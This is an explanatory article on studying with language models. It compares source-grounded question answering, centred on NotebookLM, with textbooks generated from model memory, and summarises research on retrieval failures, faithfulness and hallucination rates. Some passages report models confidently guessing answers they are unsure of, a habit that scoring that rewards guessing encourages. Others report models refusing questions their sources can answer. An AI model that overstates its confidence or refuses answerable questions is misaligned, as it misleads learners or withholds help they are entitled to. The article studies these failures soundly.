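# Studying with language models: answering questions over a source text compared with generating a textbook from scratch

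## What are the two ways of studying with a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models. A learner can study with a language model in two ways. In grounded answering, the learner supplies a document, called the source text, and the model is instructed to answer questions about it using only what it contains. In free generation, the learner names a subject without supplying a document, and the model writes an explanation or a whole textbook from what it retained in training.

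Suppose a psychology student taking introductory statistics has been assigned a chapter on hypothesis testing. She uploads the PDF to a study tool and asks why the author rejects the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect) at a p-value of 0.03 but not at 0.08. The tool finds the paragraphs on the 0.05 threshold and answers in four or five sentences, with links to those paragraphs. She can also ask for a simpler explanation or ten quiz questions. The tool keeps the chapter's notation, definitions and order of topics, which presumably match the exam's.

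She could instead open a general chatbot and ask for an introduction to statistics for someone who last did algebra six years ago, with every example from sleep research. The model proposes a table of contents. She removes a chapter, asks for more on probability, and then has the model write the chapters in order. By the evening she has a book that no one has read before and that may fit her better than anything in the library.

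### Memory, context window and retrieval

Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. To write, the model predicts one token, appends it to the text and predicts the next. After training, the model has no collection of texts of its own to consult, only what its parameters preserve of the training text. This is the model memory (papers call it parametric knowledge). The parameters preserve the definition of a standard deviation well because thousands of textbooks repeat it. They may not preserve a detail from one obscure monograph as well, and they hold no reliable record of which text a statement came from.

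The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at one time. It has to hold the question, the conversation so far and any document the learner supplies. According to the University of Virginia's guide *NotebookLM*, the Google study tool of that name has a context window of up to one million tokens, which the guide equates with an entire textbook.

Putting a chapter in the context window does not change the model's parameters. *A Critical Look at NotebookLM*, a review by the University of Michigan's teaching consultants, wrongly describes the tool as trained solely on the documents that users put into it. Google does not train the tool on uploads unless the user sends feedback, according to its help page *Learn about Gemini Notebook*. The model already had its memory from training before the student uploaded her chapter, and the chapter adds to that memory without replacing it.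 So when a tool keeps to the source, the model is following an instruction, which it can do well or badly.

The tool needs retrieval when the documents are too long for the model's context window. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* lists a free account's limits as 50 sources per notebook and 500,000 words per source, or 25 million words in total. A million-token window holds roughly 750,000 words of English, so a full notebook would be more than thirty times too long. Google says the tool first retrieves the information most relevant to the question and then builds a response from it. Systems of this kind commonly cut the documents into passages, score each passage for its similarity to the question and give the model the highest-scoring ones. If the student asks about "significance" and her chapter uses only the term "rejection regions", the search may miss the passage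 she needs, which is presumably why Google advises users to make their questions more specific.

### Faithful is not the same as true

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the source text, whether or not the source is right, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. If the student's material contains an error, an answer that repeats the error is faithful but inaccurate, and one that corrects it is accurate but unfaithful.

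| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The chapter's author defines the p-value as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The answer repeats the definition. | The lecturer's notes contain a common slip: a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. The answer repeats the slip. |
| **Unfaithful** | The chapter has nothing on the history of the t-test. The answer adds that William Gosset worked out its mathematics while employed at the Guinness brewery. | In the chapter, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In the answer, doubling the sample halves the standard error. |

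Grounding can move answers into the top row of this table, but their column then depends on the source. If the lecturer made a mistake in the source, a perfectly faithful tool will repeat it to every student in the course.

Anyone who scores answers strictly for faithfulness has to mark the sentence about Gosset as an error, since nothing in the chapter supports it, but the student may still be glad of it. She would be even happier if the model corrected the slip about p-values in the notes, though that would also be unfaithful. Whether such an addition is a fault depends on whether she is using the tool to learn what her lecturer will examine or to learn statistics.

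A book that the model writes from memory has no source text to be faithful to, so the rows no longer apply and only the difference between true and false is left. A tool whose answers are 95% faithful and a chatbot whose chapters are 95% accurate are therefore being measured on different things. A beginner can check faithfulness by comparing an answer with the chapter, but to check whether a sentence in the custom book is true, she needs a second reference or someone who already knows statistics.

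### Where the tools stand between the two methods

NotebookLM is the best-known product built for grounded answering. Google introduced it in 2023 as Project Tailwind and renamed it Gemini Notebook on July 16, 2026. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) reports more than 30 million users. It is still the same standalone product, so research on NotebookLM covers earlier versions of the current tool.

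The user uploads PDFs, slides, web pages, recordings or pasted text and then asks questions in a chat panel. Google states in *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* that chat responses "only use data from your sources". Each answer has citations. Hovering over one shows the quoted text, and clicking on it opens that place in the document. Since late October 2026, students may not need their own PDF. Gangwar (2026) reported in *You can now easily find and add textbooks in Gemini Notebook* that users in the United States and India can add hundreds of textbooks from OpenStax, the Open Textbook Library and the Indian publisher S. Chand. Downes (2026) tried the feature in *Gemini Notebook makes hundreds of textbooks available to help students learn*, found that it worked and also found books from eCampus Ontario. Johnson and Houghteling (2026) announced in *Expert Intelligence* that readers can also use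 commercial books they have bought, under a scheme covering more than 100,000 titles from Google's ebook shop.

It is now less clear how strictly the tool keeps to this material. In Google's *Frequently asked questions*, which still uses the old product name, the company promises abstention, meaning that the tool declines to answer when the answer is not in the sources. Under the new name, Google writes only that it designed the tool to answer from uploaded sources. On the page where it mentions using only the user's sources, Google also describes a newer form of chat that can search the web and run code, and that works "with or without sources". The company labels these functions experimental. In the Gemini app, Google's general chatbot, chats in the same notebook can include web searches and any other Gemini tool, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*. Whether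 the product is confined to a student's chapter therefore depends on which form of chat she is using.

A source can itself be written by a language model. Google explains that one feature, Deep Research, browses up to hundreds of websites and writes a report of several pages, which the user can then import into the notebook as a source. Users can also paste in text, so the psychology student could add her custom book on statistics and ask questions about it. The answers would cite chapters written by a chatbot, and even if they were entirely faithful to those chapters, their truth would still depend on the model's memory.

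Study notebooks, which Google added to the Gemini app in June 2026, fall between the two ways of studying, and how close they are to either depends on whether the student uploads a source text. In *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning*, Kirtikar and Walport (2026) explain that students "type a prompt or upload class materials", take a diagnostic quiz and receive a plan of short lessons, which the system revises as quiz results come in. According to Walport (2026), in *5 ways to learn with study notebooks in the Gemini app*, the system breaks the learning goal into more than 100 objectives and sorts the topics into strengths, focus areas and those not yet started. If the student has uploaded her syllabus and readings, the practice quizzes draw on them. She can also skip the upload and just tell Gemini what she wants to learn, as Lanquist (2026) describes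 in *Here's how to make study notebooks in the Gemini app*. Lessons made without a source text are much closer to free generation, although the screen looks much the same. *Google removes the age barrier for Gemini study notebooks* (McNeal, 2026) reported in September that Google was opening the feature to users of any age with a school or work account, if an administrator permits it.

Asking a general chatbot to write a book is the clearest example of free generation, but even then a learner can bring in a source. Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* describes a tutoring mode that starts from any typed question and a shortcut for adults in the United States, who can type "@OpenStax" in a prompt to have the chatbot draw on that publisher's textbooks. Many chatbots can also search the web, so a chapter that seems to come only from the model's memory may be partly based on retrieved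 pages.

### Why a learner might want one or the other

When a student works from a source text, an author has already decided what a beginner needs to know before the t-test, an editor or reviewer has caught some of the mistakes, and a lecturer has chosen the book because it matches the course. OpenStax, which publishes free textbooks, advertises them in *Free college textbooks, peer-reviewed* as written by subject experts and peer-reviewed. Peer review does not catch every error, but readers have had many chances to report mistakes in a book that many classes have used. The match with the course also matters a good deal. In *NotebookLM is transforming student success at FSU*, a post on Google's blog, Fozard (2026), Florida State University's chief information officer, recommends the tool to teachers, saying that it keeps students anchored to the professor's curriculum.

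A generated book can be tailored to its reader. A standard statistics text may assume calculus, or take its examples from factory quality control when the reader is a nurse. Some subjects have no good text at any level, such as a software package released last spring or a specialised topic in a language with few textbooks. A learner with no syllabus to follow also gives up less by working without a source. Learners can instead have the model rework an existing textbook to their level, but this source-based rewriting has its own problems. Readers who have no good text on their subject have the strongest reason to generate a book, but they also have the least to check it against. The model may have learned little about the subject for the same reason that there are few books on it.

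### Google's statements about accuracy, and a review from Michigan

Advocates of grounded answering usually cite accuracy first. Fozard calls NotebookLM "strictly grounded" in its sources, under a heading about accuracy. The University of Virginia guide presents grounding as a way to prevent hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. But Google warns on its help pages that NotebookLM can make mistakes and that users should double-check its answers.

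Google has published figures on NotebookLM, but the student can't use them to answer the question. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026), in *Do better research with NotebookLM*, reported that after an upgrade in June the tool beat its previous version in more than 65% of side-by-side comparisons on average, and in 69.9% of those on large documents. These win rates don't show how often either version is wrong. A drop from thirty wrong answers in a hundred to twenty might produce them, as might a drop from three to two. According to a footnote, "accuracy and quality" covers correctness, relevance and groundedness against the user's uploaded sources. This is close to faithfulness, so an answer that repeated the lecturer's slip about p-values might well pass.

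The Michigan review is a small but useful counterweight. It examines the tool's output, not what students learn from it. The reviewers built three notebooks while the product was still called NotebookLM: one with fifty documents from course readings, one with two textbooks on the same subject, and one with links to web pages about the university's own technology services. They wrote that the rate of made-up statements "feels much lower" than with other language models, but that it would take research to prove this. They published no counts. They also asked a handful of instructors to judge the chat's answers to typical take-home exam questions. The instructors agreed that the answers would pass but lacked the analysis required for full marks.

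Most of the errors that Michigan's reviewers describe were outside the chat. Infographics and slide decks, then still in a test phase, often contained typos and incorrect information. Most of the errors in the podcasts, blog posts and videos came from the notebook of web pages, where the tool filled gaps in the university's policies with generic-sounding material that was wrong but harmless. Those statements belong in the bottom right cell of the table, unfaithful and false, and most likely came from the model's memory of what such policies usually contain.

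The way the tool imports web pages may have widened the gaps. When a user adds a link, Google imports only the text of that page, not its images or subpages. A policy on a subpage would have been missing from the notebook. Every histogram in the psychology student's chapter would also have been missing if she had linked to a web edition that shows its graphs as images.

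## How does a model answer from a supplied text, and where does it go wrong?

If a study tool misses the histograms in a web chapter, the language model never receives them. Errors can also arise when the tool splits the file into passages, when it selects some of them for the prompt (the text the model receives), when the model writes the answer, and when the tool attaches citations. Researchers have studied these errors mainly by scoring models' answers, not by testing what students learn from those answers.

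### Finding the passages

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, and software has to work out the sentences, table rows and equations from those positions. This usually works for ordinary prose but may fail for formulas. The psychology student's chapter gives the standard error of a mean as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the sample size. If the software drops the root sign, the passage reads s/n, which wrongly implies that doubling the sample size halves the standard error. A model that repeats this formula is accurately reproducing the text it received, but that text differs from the page the student sees.

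Tables are harder still, because a number can't be interpreted without its row and column headings. Some newer tools avoid text extraction by giving the model pictures of the pages, but then the model has to read the table itself. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human-written questions about real PDFs. On tables from financial reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% even when it received exactly the right pages. Adding hand-typed copies of the tables raised its score to 68.5%. On tables from academic documents, which are presumably closer to those in a statistics book, the typed copies added only 5.7 points.

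After reading the file, the tool cuts the text into passages. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built on GPT-4 that cut course materials into pieces of 4,000 characters and typically gave the model the best two, about three textbook pages in total. A cut can separate a rule from its exception, or a symbol from the sentence that defines it. Longer passages make this rarer, but each covers several topics, which makes the search less precise.

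To compare passages with a question, a second model, called an embedding model, turns each of them into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine similarity between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. Some systems then use a slower model to rerank the highest-scoring passages. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) presents one such system, a business-school tutor called CourseChat.

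A high similarity score shows that a passage resembles the question, but the passage may not answer it. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) reports this problem with posts from a course forum. Students often cite an exercise by its number, and "question 3b" looks nothing like the text of that exercise. Similarity search left the right exercise out of its top ten results between a sixth and a half of the time, depending on the kind of post. When students asked about a concept, old quiz and exam questions took an average of 7.5 of the top ten places and crowded out the lectures that explained it.

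Long documents make the search harder. One of the page-search systems that Sourati and colleagues tested put 88.2% of the needed pages among its first three results in documents of up to 20 pages, but only 78.9% in documents of 101 to 300 pages. In those longer documents, a search on extracted text found only 53.0%. The page-search system also did worse when the answer depended on two or more pages (70.0%) than when it depended on one (85.2%).

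### A definition without its condition

Suppose the student has given twelve people a memory test after a full night's sleep and again after a short one. She asks her study tool, "When may I use a t-test?" Her textbook says on page 210 that the t-test compares the means of two groups when the population standard deviation is unknown. On page 270, in a chapter on repeated measurements, it says that this test assumes independent observations, and that researchers who measure the same people twice should instead analyse the difference between each person's two scores.

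The passage on page 210 contains "t-test", "two groups" and "use", and it scores, say, 0.83. The passage on page 270 refers to "the earlier procedure" and "difference scores", and it ranks nineteenth with a score of 0.47. The tool passes the top five passages to the model, which answers that she may use a t-test to compare two group means when she does not know the population standard deviation. The answer cites page 210, where she finds the same statement.

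Checking the answer against the five retrieved passages would find nothing wrong. But the student asked when she *may* use the test, so she will read the one condition in the answer as the only one. She treats her twelve people as two separate groups of twelve, which ignores the pairing of the scores, and she may miss a real effect of sleep.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls this kind of failure a missed retrieval, meaning that the information is in the document but not in the passages the model received. A better model would not find page 270 either, because it would get the same five passages. At best it could warn her that the book may set further conditions elsewhere.

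*Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about whole books. The system failed most often on questions that depended on two specific scenes, and it did best when it answered from summaries of the whole book without retrieving any passages. Summaries suit questions about a plot or an overall argument, but they may well leave out a condition as small as the one on page 270.

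### Writing the answer

In the assistant that Liu and colleagues built, the prompt contains the retrieved materials along with a description of the course, the conversation so far, the instructor's rules and the student's question. Both the prompt and what the model learned in training influence every word of the answer, and the answer does not show which parts came from which source.

A model can misread a passage even when it has the right one. One student asked the assistant about the average time a computer needs to fetch data when it checks a small, fast store (the cache) first and reads main memory only if the data isn't there. If h is the share of requests that the cache can serve, c the time to check the cache and m the time to read main memory, the average is h × c + (1 − h) × (c + m). The assistant misinterpreted the formula and got the wrong result. In another conversation, it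 made a mistake in the last step of a calculation and gave an answer nearly double the correct value.

How strictly a model keeps to the passages depends heavily on its instructions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models short reference texts and asked three-part questions, some parts of which the texts did not cover. Without an instruction to keep to the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and point out any gaps cut these figures to 0% and 6%. A student who pastes a chapter into a general chatbot can add such a sentence too.

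Most of the errors that remained were exaggerations. According to one text, most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but the model's answer left out "most" and gave 6.5 as the score needed. Statistics chapters often use words like "most", "usually" and "approximately", and dropping one can make a rule of thumb read like an exact law. It is hard to say how common this is, because one AI judge found unsupported additions in 2% and 8% of the covered parts, while a stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi's own blind labels matched the stronger judge's on only 22 of 30 parts. He also wrote all 30 test cases himself, so the study is best read as a pilot, as he calls it.

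Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found much the same in finished products, including NotebookLM. They asked five questions about up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. Two of NotebookLM's 15 responses contained unsupported statements, compared with 10 of 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini. With so few responses, the gap could be due to chance. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they presented one person's opinion as fact, or described a document's purpose or audience without basis in the text. If the student's textbook quotes a psychologist who wants to abolish significance testing, a tool that makes this kind of error might state that significance testing is obsolete.

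Sometimes the source and the model's memory disagree, as with the lecturer's slip about p-values. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) imitated such slips by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The small models he tested were supposed to decline to answer. According to Mohammadi's summary, instructing them to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A passage with a planted error looks like any other, so the model has to check it against its memory to catch the error, and an instruction to use only the source discourages that.

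A model that relies on memory may contradict the source. Suppose a lecturer's notes define sample variance by dividing by n, while most textbooks divide by n − 1. A model that answers from memory without saying so will give the student the textbook formula, and she will lose marks in the exam. It would be better to give the notes' formula and mention that other books differ, but a tool restricted to the source cannot mention the difference.

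The tool then attaches its citations. Shapiro and Lindemann point out that a citation can link to a real and relevant passage even when the answer gets that passage's conditions wrong.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

A similarity search set to return five passages returns five even when none contains the answer. Developers can set a minimum score, as CourseChat's did, but the filter may discard a useful passage, which Shapiro and Lindemann list as a possible cause of poor answers. Without a minimum score, the model itself has to recognize that the answer is missing.

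Small and medium-sized models are bad at judging whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the model, they answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Presumably the model was more willing to decline when it had no passages.

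Passages that come close to the answer without stating it are especially risky. *CLADE* (2026) put 856 biomedical questions to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some passages named only the answer's general family, such as a group of diseases, and others mentioned neither the answer nor its family. The models abstained 13.8 percentage points less often when the passage named the family. If the student's chapter recommends "a nonparametric test" without saying which, a model is probably more likely to supply a name from memory than if the chapter had not mentioned a test.

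Larger models also tend to answer questions that the source text doesn't answer. *XL-DocBench* (2026), by researchers at Wuhan University and Microsoft, uses professional documents that average about 300 pages and includes 218 questions with no answer in them. GPT-5.4 handled 70.6% of these questions correctly when it received the text of the whole document, but only 22.0% inside a retrieval system called MDocAgent and 60.7% inside another, SimpleDoc. According to the researchers, partly relevant pages lead the model to answer.

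Models can also decline to answer too readily. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen model abstained on 12% of questions that it had enough information to answer, and small models such as Llama 3.1 8B also tended to do this. If a model tells a student that her chapter does not cover a topic when it does, she may wrongly conclude that the topic will not be in the exam.

### Putting the whole document in the context window

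The tool can skip the splitting and searching and give the model the entire document. The prompt then includes both the definition on page 210 and the condition on page 270, though the model still has to connect them.

This means processing far more text for each question. A 400-page textbook with 500 words per page has 200,000 words, about eighty times as many as five 500-word passages. Processing the extra text costs more and can take longer, although developers can store part of the computation and reuse it for the next question.

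Sourati and colleagues compared three ways of supplying a document: only the pages that contain the answer, the three pages that ranked highest in a search, and all the pages. The percentages are accuracy scores, with half credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Pages with the answer | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
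| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |

The two newest models in the table, Claude and GPT-6 Astra, did better with all the pages than with three retrieved ones, and the two older models did worse. But the newer two used the weaker of two page-search systems, so some of their gain may only reflect poorer searching. The comparison also isn't a true test of the context window, because the models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings.

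These scores are probably too optimistic for the t-test problem, because about 85% of the questions on tables and complex layouts needed only one page. The genre closest to textbooks, manuals and tutorials, was the hardest of the five. Nine models given retrieved pages averaged 48.4% on it, though it had only 68 questions.

### How often do models invent an answer?

To score answers about a real document, somebody has to read it and write an answer key. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, JV Roig (2025), a researcher at the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza, describes a method called RIKER that starts with the facts and generates documents from them. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents which property and for how much, then uses templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, in which the same people appear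 consistently. The program marks each answer by comparing it with the database, so no language model writes the documents or marks the answers. Because the facts are invented, no model can know them from training.

Some questions require a fact from a single document, such as the monthly rent in one lease. Others require adding up or comparing facts across documents. About a tenth of the questions in the 2025 study were traps, such as a question about a landlord who appears in none of the documents, or about the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct response to a trap is that the information is unknown or does not apply, and any specific answer is a fabrication.

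*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) reports results for 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from tests that used 172 billion tokens. With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Top models more typically fabricated 5 to 7% of the time, and the median model about 25%. With 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate was 3.19%. With 200,000 tokens (about 150,000 words, the length of a textbook), every model's rate was above 10%. These are best-case figures because Roig chose the setting that produced the fewest fabrications for each model.

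Only 11 of the 35 models took the longest test, and GLM 4.5 was not one of them, so the rise from 1.19% to over 10% compares different models. The effect of length also varied widely between models. From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next's rate rose from 7.04% to 10.25%, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7.04% to 69.53%. These percentages count only questions that the documents cannot answer, so a rate of 10% does not mean that a tenth of a student's answers would be invented.

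Some models were good at finding facts but still fabricated answers often. On questions with an answer in a single document, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.18% and GLM 4.5 Air 91.47%. On the trap questions, which have no answer in the documents, Llama fabricated 49.50% of the time and GLM 3.37%. A model that always gives the most plausible rent in the documents will do well on ordinary questions, where the right rent is there to find. It fails when there is none, because it then has to reject even the best candidate. Roig suspects that training makes the difference, since the Llama 3 models fabricated often at every size and the GLM models seldom did on short documents, but he did not train any models to test this.

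The exact rates are less reliable than one would expect from the number of tokens. In the 2025 study, Qwen3 Next fabricated answers 40.9% of the time at 32,000 tokens, compared with 7.04% in 2026. The 2025 study's shortest test had only about eleven trap questions, each asked eight times, so a few awkward questions could have produced most of the difference.

Leases also differ from textbooks in that a model that invents the rent of a fictional property is almost certainly wrong, while what it adds from memory to a statistics chapter may be true and useful to a student, like the sentence about Gosset. Roig's rules for absent information would still count such an addition as a fabrication. The study also covers only open models that were available around Christmas 2025, which excludes models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers do not release the parameters.

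*XL-DocBench* includes closed models and uses real documents from law, finance, medicine and other fields. The best system, GPT-5.4 with SimpleDoc, answered 44.0% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 37.3% correctly when it received the whole text, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 39.8%. The questions closest to the t-test example are about whether a case complies with a rule, including its exceptions. The best system got 49.2% of those right, and GPT-5.4 with the whole text got 32.8%. These scores are low partly by design, because the researchers removed questions that were too easy and almost three quarters of the rest depend on several pages. A student who asks what a standard deviation is can expect much better results, but her question about the t-test is closer to the questions in this benchmark.

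### Errors in real courses

Assistants have had better results in real courses, where students do not write their questions to expose a model's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues checked 600 conversations from three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. They judged 92.33% of the responses correct and helpful and 5.5% unhelpful or irrelevant. The other 13 responses (2.17%) contained errors, nearly half of them mistakes in calculation and the rest misunderstandings of concepts.

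Four of the five authors are affiliated with the company HiTA AI, and the team was evaluating its own system. The assistant gave hints instead of answers to homework questions, and hints contain fewer statements that can be wrong. GPT-4 had also learned a lot of introductory computer science in training, so it might have answered many of the questions just as well without the course materials, but the team did not test this. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) cites an evaluation of another chatbot, in a databases course, that found 88% of its answers accurate when checked against the course content.

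Incomplete answers may be a bigger problem than invented ones. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted 100 failed answers about software documentation by cause. The answers came from two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. About half reproduced an exact detail incorrectly, such as a command or a version number. In 24, the model left out part of what the question required although the relevant text was in the prompt, and in 19 the search had missed the passage. Only 4 failed because they added unsupported statements. A faithfulness check looks for unsupported statements, so it can pass an answer that leaves out much of what the student needs.

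## What goes wrong when a model writes a textbook from memory?

A model can write a short explanation in one reply, but it usually writes a textbook in stages, each building on text it wrote earlier. Researchers have studied errors in model-written text mostly in answers of a few paragraphs, so any error rate for a whole book is an extrapolation. They scored the text and did not test learners.

### From outline to answer key

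Once the psychology student has settled the outline of her custom statistics book, which might have twelve chapters, she or a program prompts the model to write the sections one at a time, in order. At the end of each chapter, the model writes exercises and solves them to make an answer key.

The request for each new section includes the outline and some or all of the finished text. The model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. If r is the student's request and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the book, the probability of the whole book is a product:

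P(x₁, …, xₙ | r) = P(x₁ | r) × P(x₂ | r, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | r, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The formula treats the student's words and the model's earlier words alike. When the model writes chapter 6, its own chapter 2 therefore influences the text much as an uploaded source influences a grounded answer, except that no author or editor has checked chapter 2.

Tools differ in how much of the earlier text they give the model. Twelve chapters of 8,000 words each come to roughly 130,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window. But resending them for every new section is expensive, so a tool may send only the outline and a short summary of each finished chapter. The summary of chapter 2 probably won't include its symbol for the sample mean, so the model may switch from M to x̄ in chapter 7.

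### How one wrong definition spreads

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their mean, while the standard error describes how much the mean would vary from one sample to the next. Suppose chapter 2 of a generated textbook defines the standard error as the spread of individual scores. Chapter 4 needs the standard error for confidence intervals, and chapter 6 needs it for the t-test.

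In a chapter 6 exercise, the reader has to test whether a mean of 7.0 hours of sleep a night differs significantly from 7.5 hours, given a sample of 25 students and a standard deviation of 1.0 hour. The standard error is 1.0/√25 = 0.2 hours, so t = (7.0 − 7.5)/0.2 = −2.5, which is significant at the 0.05 level. A model that follows its own definition divides by the standard deviation, 1.0, instead, gets −0.5 and concludes that the difference is not significant. If it solves the exercise the same way for the answer key, the key will also give −0.5, and a student who applies what the book taught her will have no reason to doubt her answer.

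The model's training data also included the correct formula in thousands of textbooks, so the model may use it in chapter 6. The book then contradicts itself, which at least gives the student a chance to notice that something is wrong. Today's best models would rarely confuse such common terms. On a specialised topic, though, a model has learned less correct material that could override a mistake in an earlier chapter.

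*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) reports the same pattern in much shorter texts. In one example, a model gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then invented a biography to fit it. When the model wrote the biography several times, the versions resembled one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the mistake. But when asked only about the profession, in a separate session, the model gave inconsistent answers.

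Fan and colleagues then measured how common this was. They turned each claim in a long answer into short questions, put these to the same model without the surrounding text, and estimated how far its replies contradicted what it had written. For GPT-4o, the average contradiction was 2.6% on LongFact, a set of long-answer questions on mostly popular topics, and 7.3% on FActScore, a set of biographies. For a Mistral model, the figures were 8.9% and 32.1%. They suggest that contradiction was higher on the biographies because many of the subjects are little known. All the models they tested are now old. Contradictions are also an imperfect measure of error, since a model can be wrong in the same way both times.

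### Why models guess

A model that has read enough English can work out the plural of a noun it has rarely seen, but no pattern connects a person's name with a birthday. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model will therefore produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. A model that wrote only true statements could be used to tell true statements from false ones. Where no pattern separates the two, this can't be done reliably, so the model must write some false ones. They show that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

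Developers could then teach the model to decline when it is unsure, but most tests give them little incentive to do so. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a 5% chance is worth taking. If each wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3 when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of tests to adopt penalties of this kind and to state them in the instructions.

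OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Newer models still guess when they are unsure. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, when working from memory, declines to answer fewer questions than Mythos 5 did, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score, counted as right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower than Mythos 5's. Anthropic's tests of another model, Opus 5, found a surprising number of cases in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Asking for a textbook probably encourages this, because in the textbooks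 that models are trained on, authors rarely admit that they don't know a date.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes another possible cause: in the later stages of training, a model can memorize false statements that it produced. To test for this, the researchers turned such statements into multiple-choice questions in which the false statement was the expected answer.

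### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon, Yona and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact.

Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it a passage like the one in which the fact normally appears, without the answer, and asking it to complete the passage. They tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking about it without that context, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model that has read "Gosset devised the t-test" should be able to answer both "What did Gosset devise?" and "Who devised the t-test?"

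Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first. The models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. They also did worse on reversed questions, such as the one asking for Gosset's name, unless they could choose from a list of answers. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered roughly 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts it had not stored.

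The high storage figures may not apply to specialised textbooks. Wikipedia is a major source of training text, and other websites repeat much of its content, whereas a detail in one monograph may appear nowhere else. This difference also explains how the study can be consistent with the argument of Kalai and colleagues, which concerns facts that appear only once in a model's training data.

The findings on recall suggest that the customization that makes a generated book attractive could also make it less accurate. A conventional statistics chapter resembles the text from which the model learned the subject, so writing one may help it recall facts that it would miss in a quiz. An unusual arrangement, such as statistics taught entirely through sleep research, may help it less. Calderon and Yona did not test this.

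### Counting false claims

Researchers measure the accuracy of a long text by splitting it into claims and checking each one. The sentence "William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published the t-test in 1908 under the name Student" contains at least four claims: he was a brewer at Guinness, he published the test, he did so in 1908, and he used that name. If the text wrongly gave the year as 1918, one of these four claims would be false, but a judge who scored whole sentences would have to mark the entire sentence wrong.

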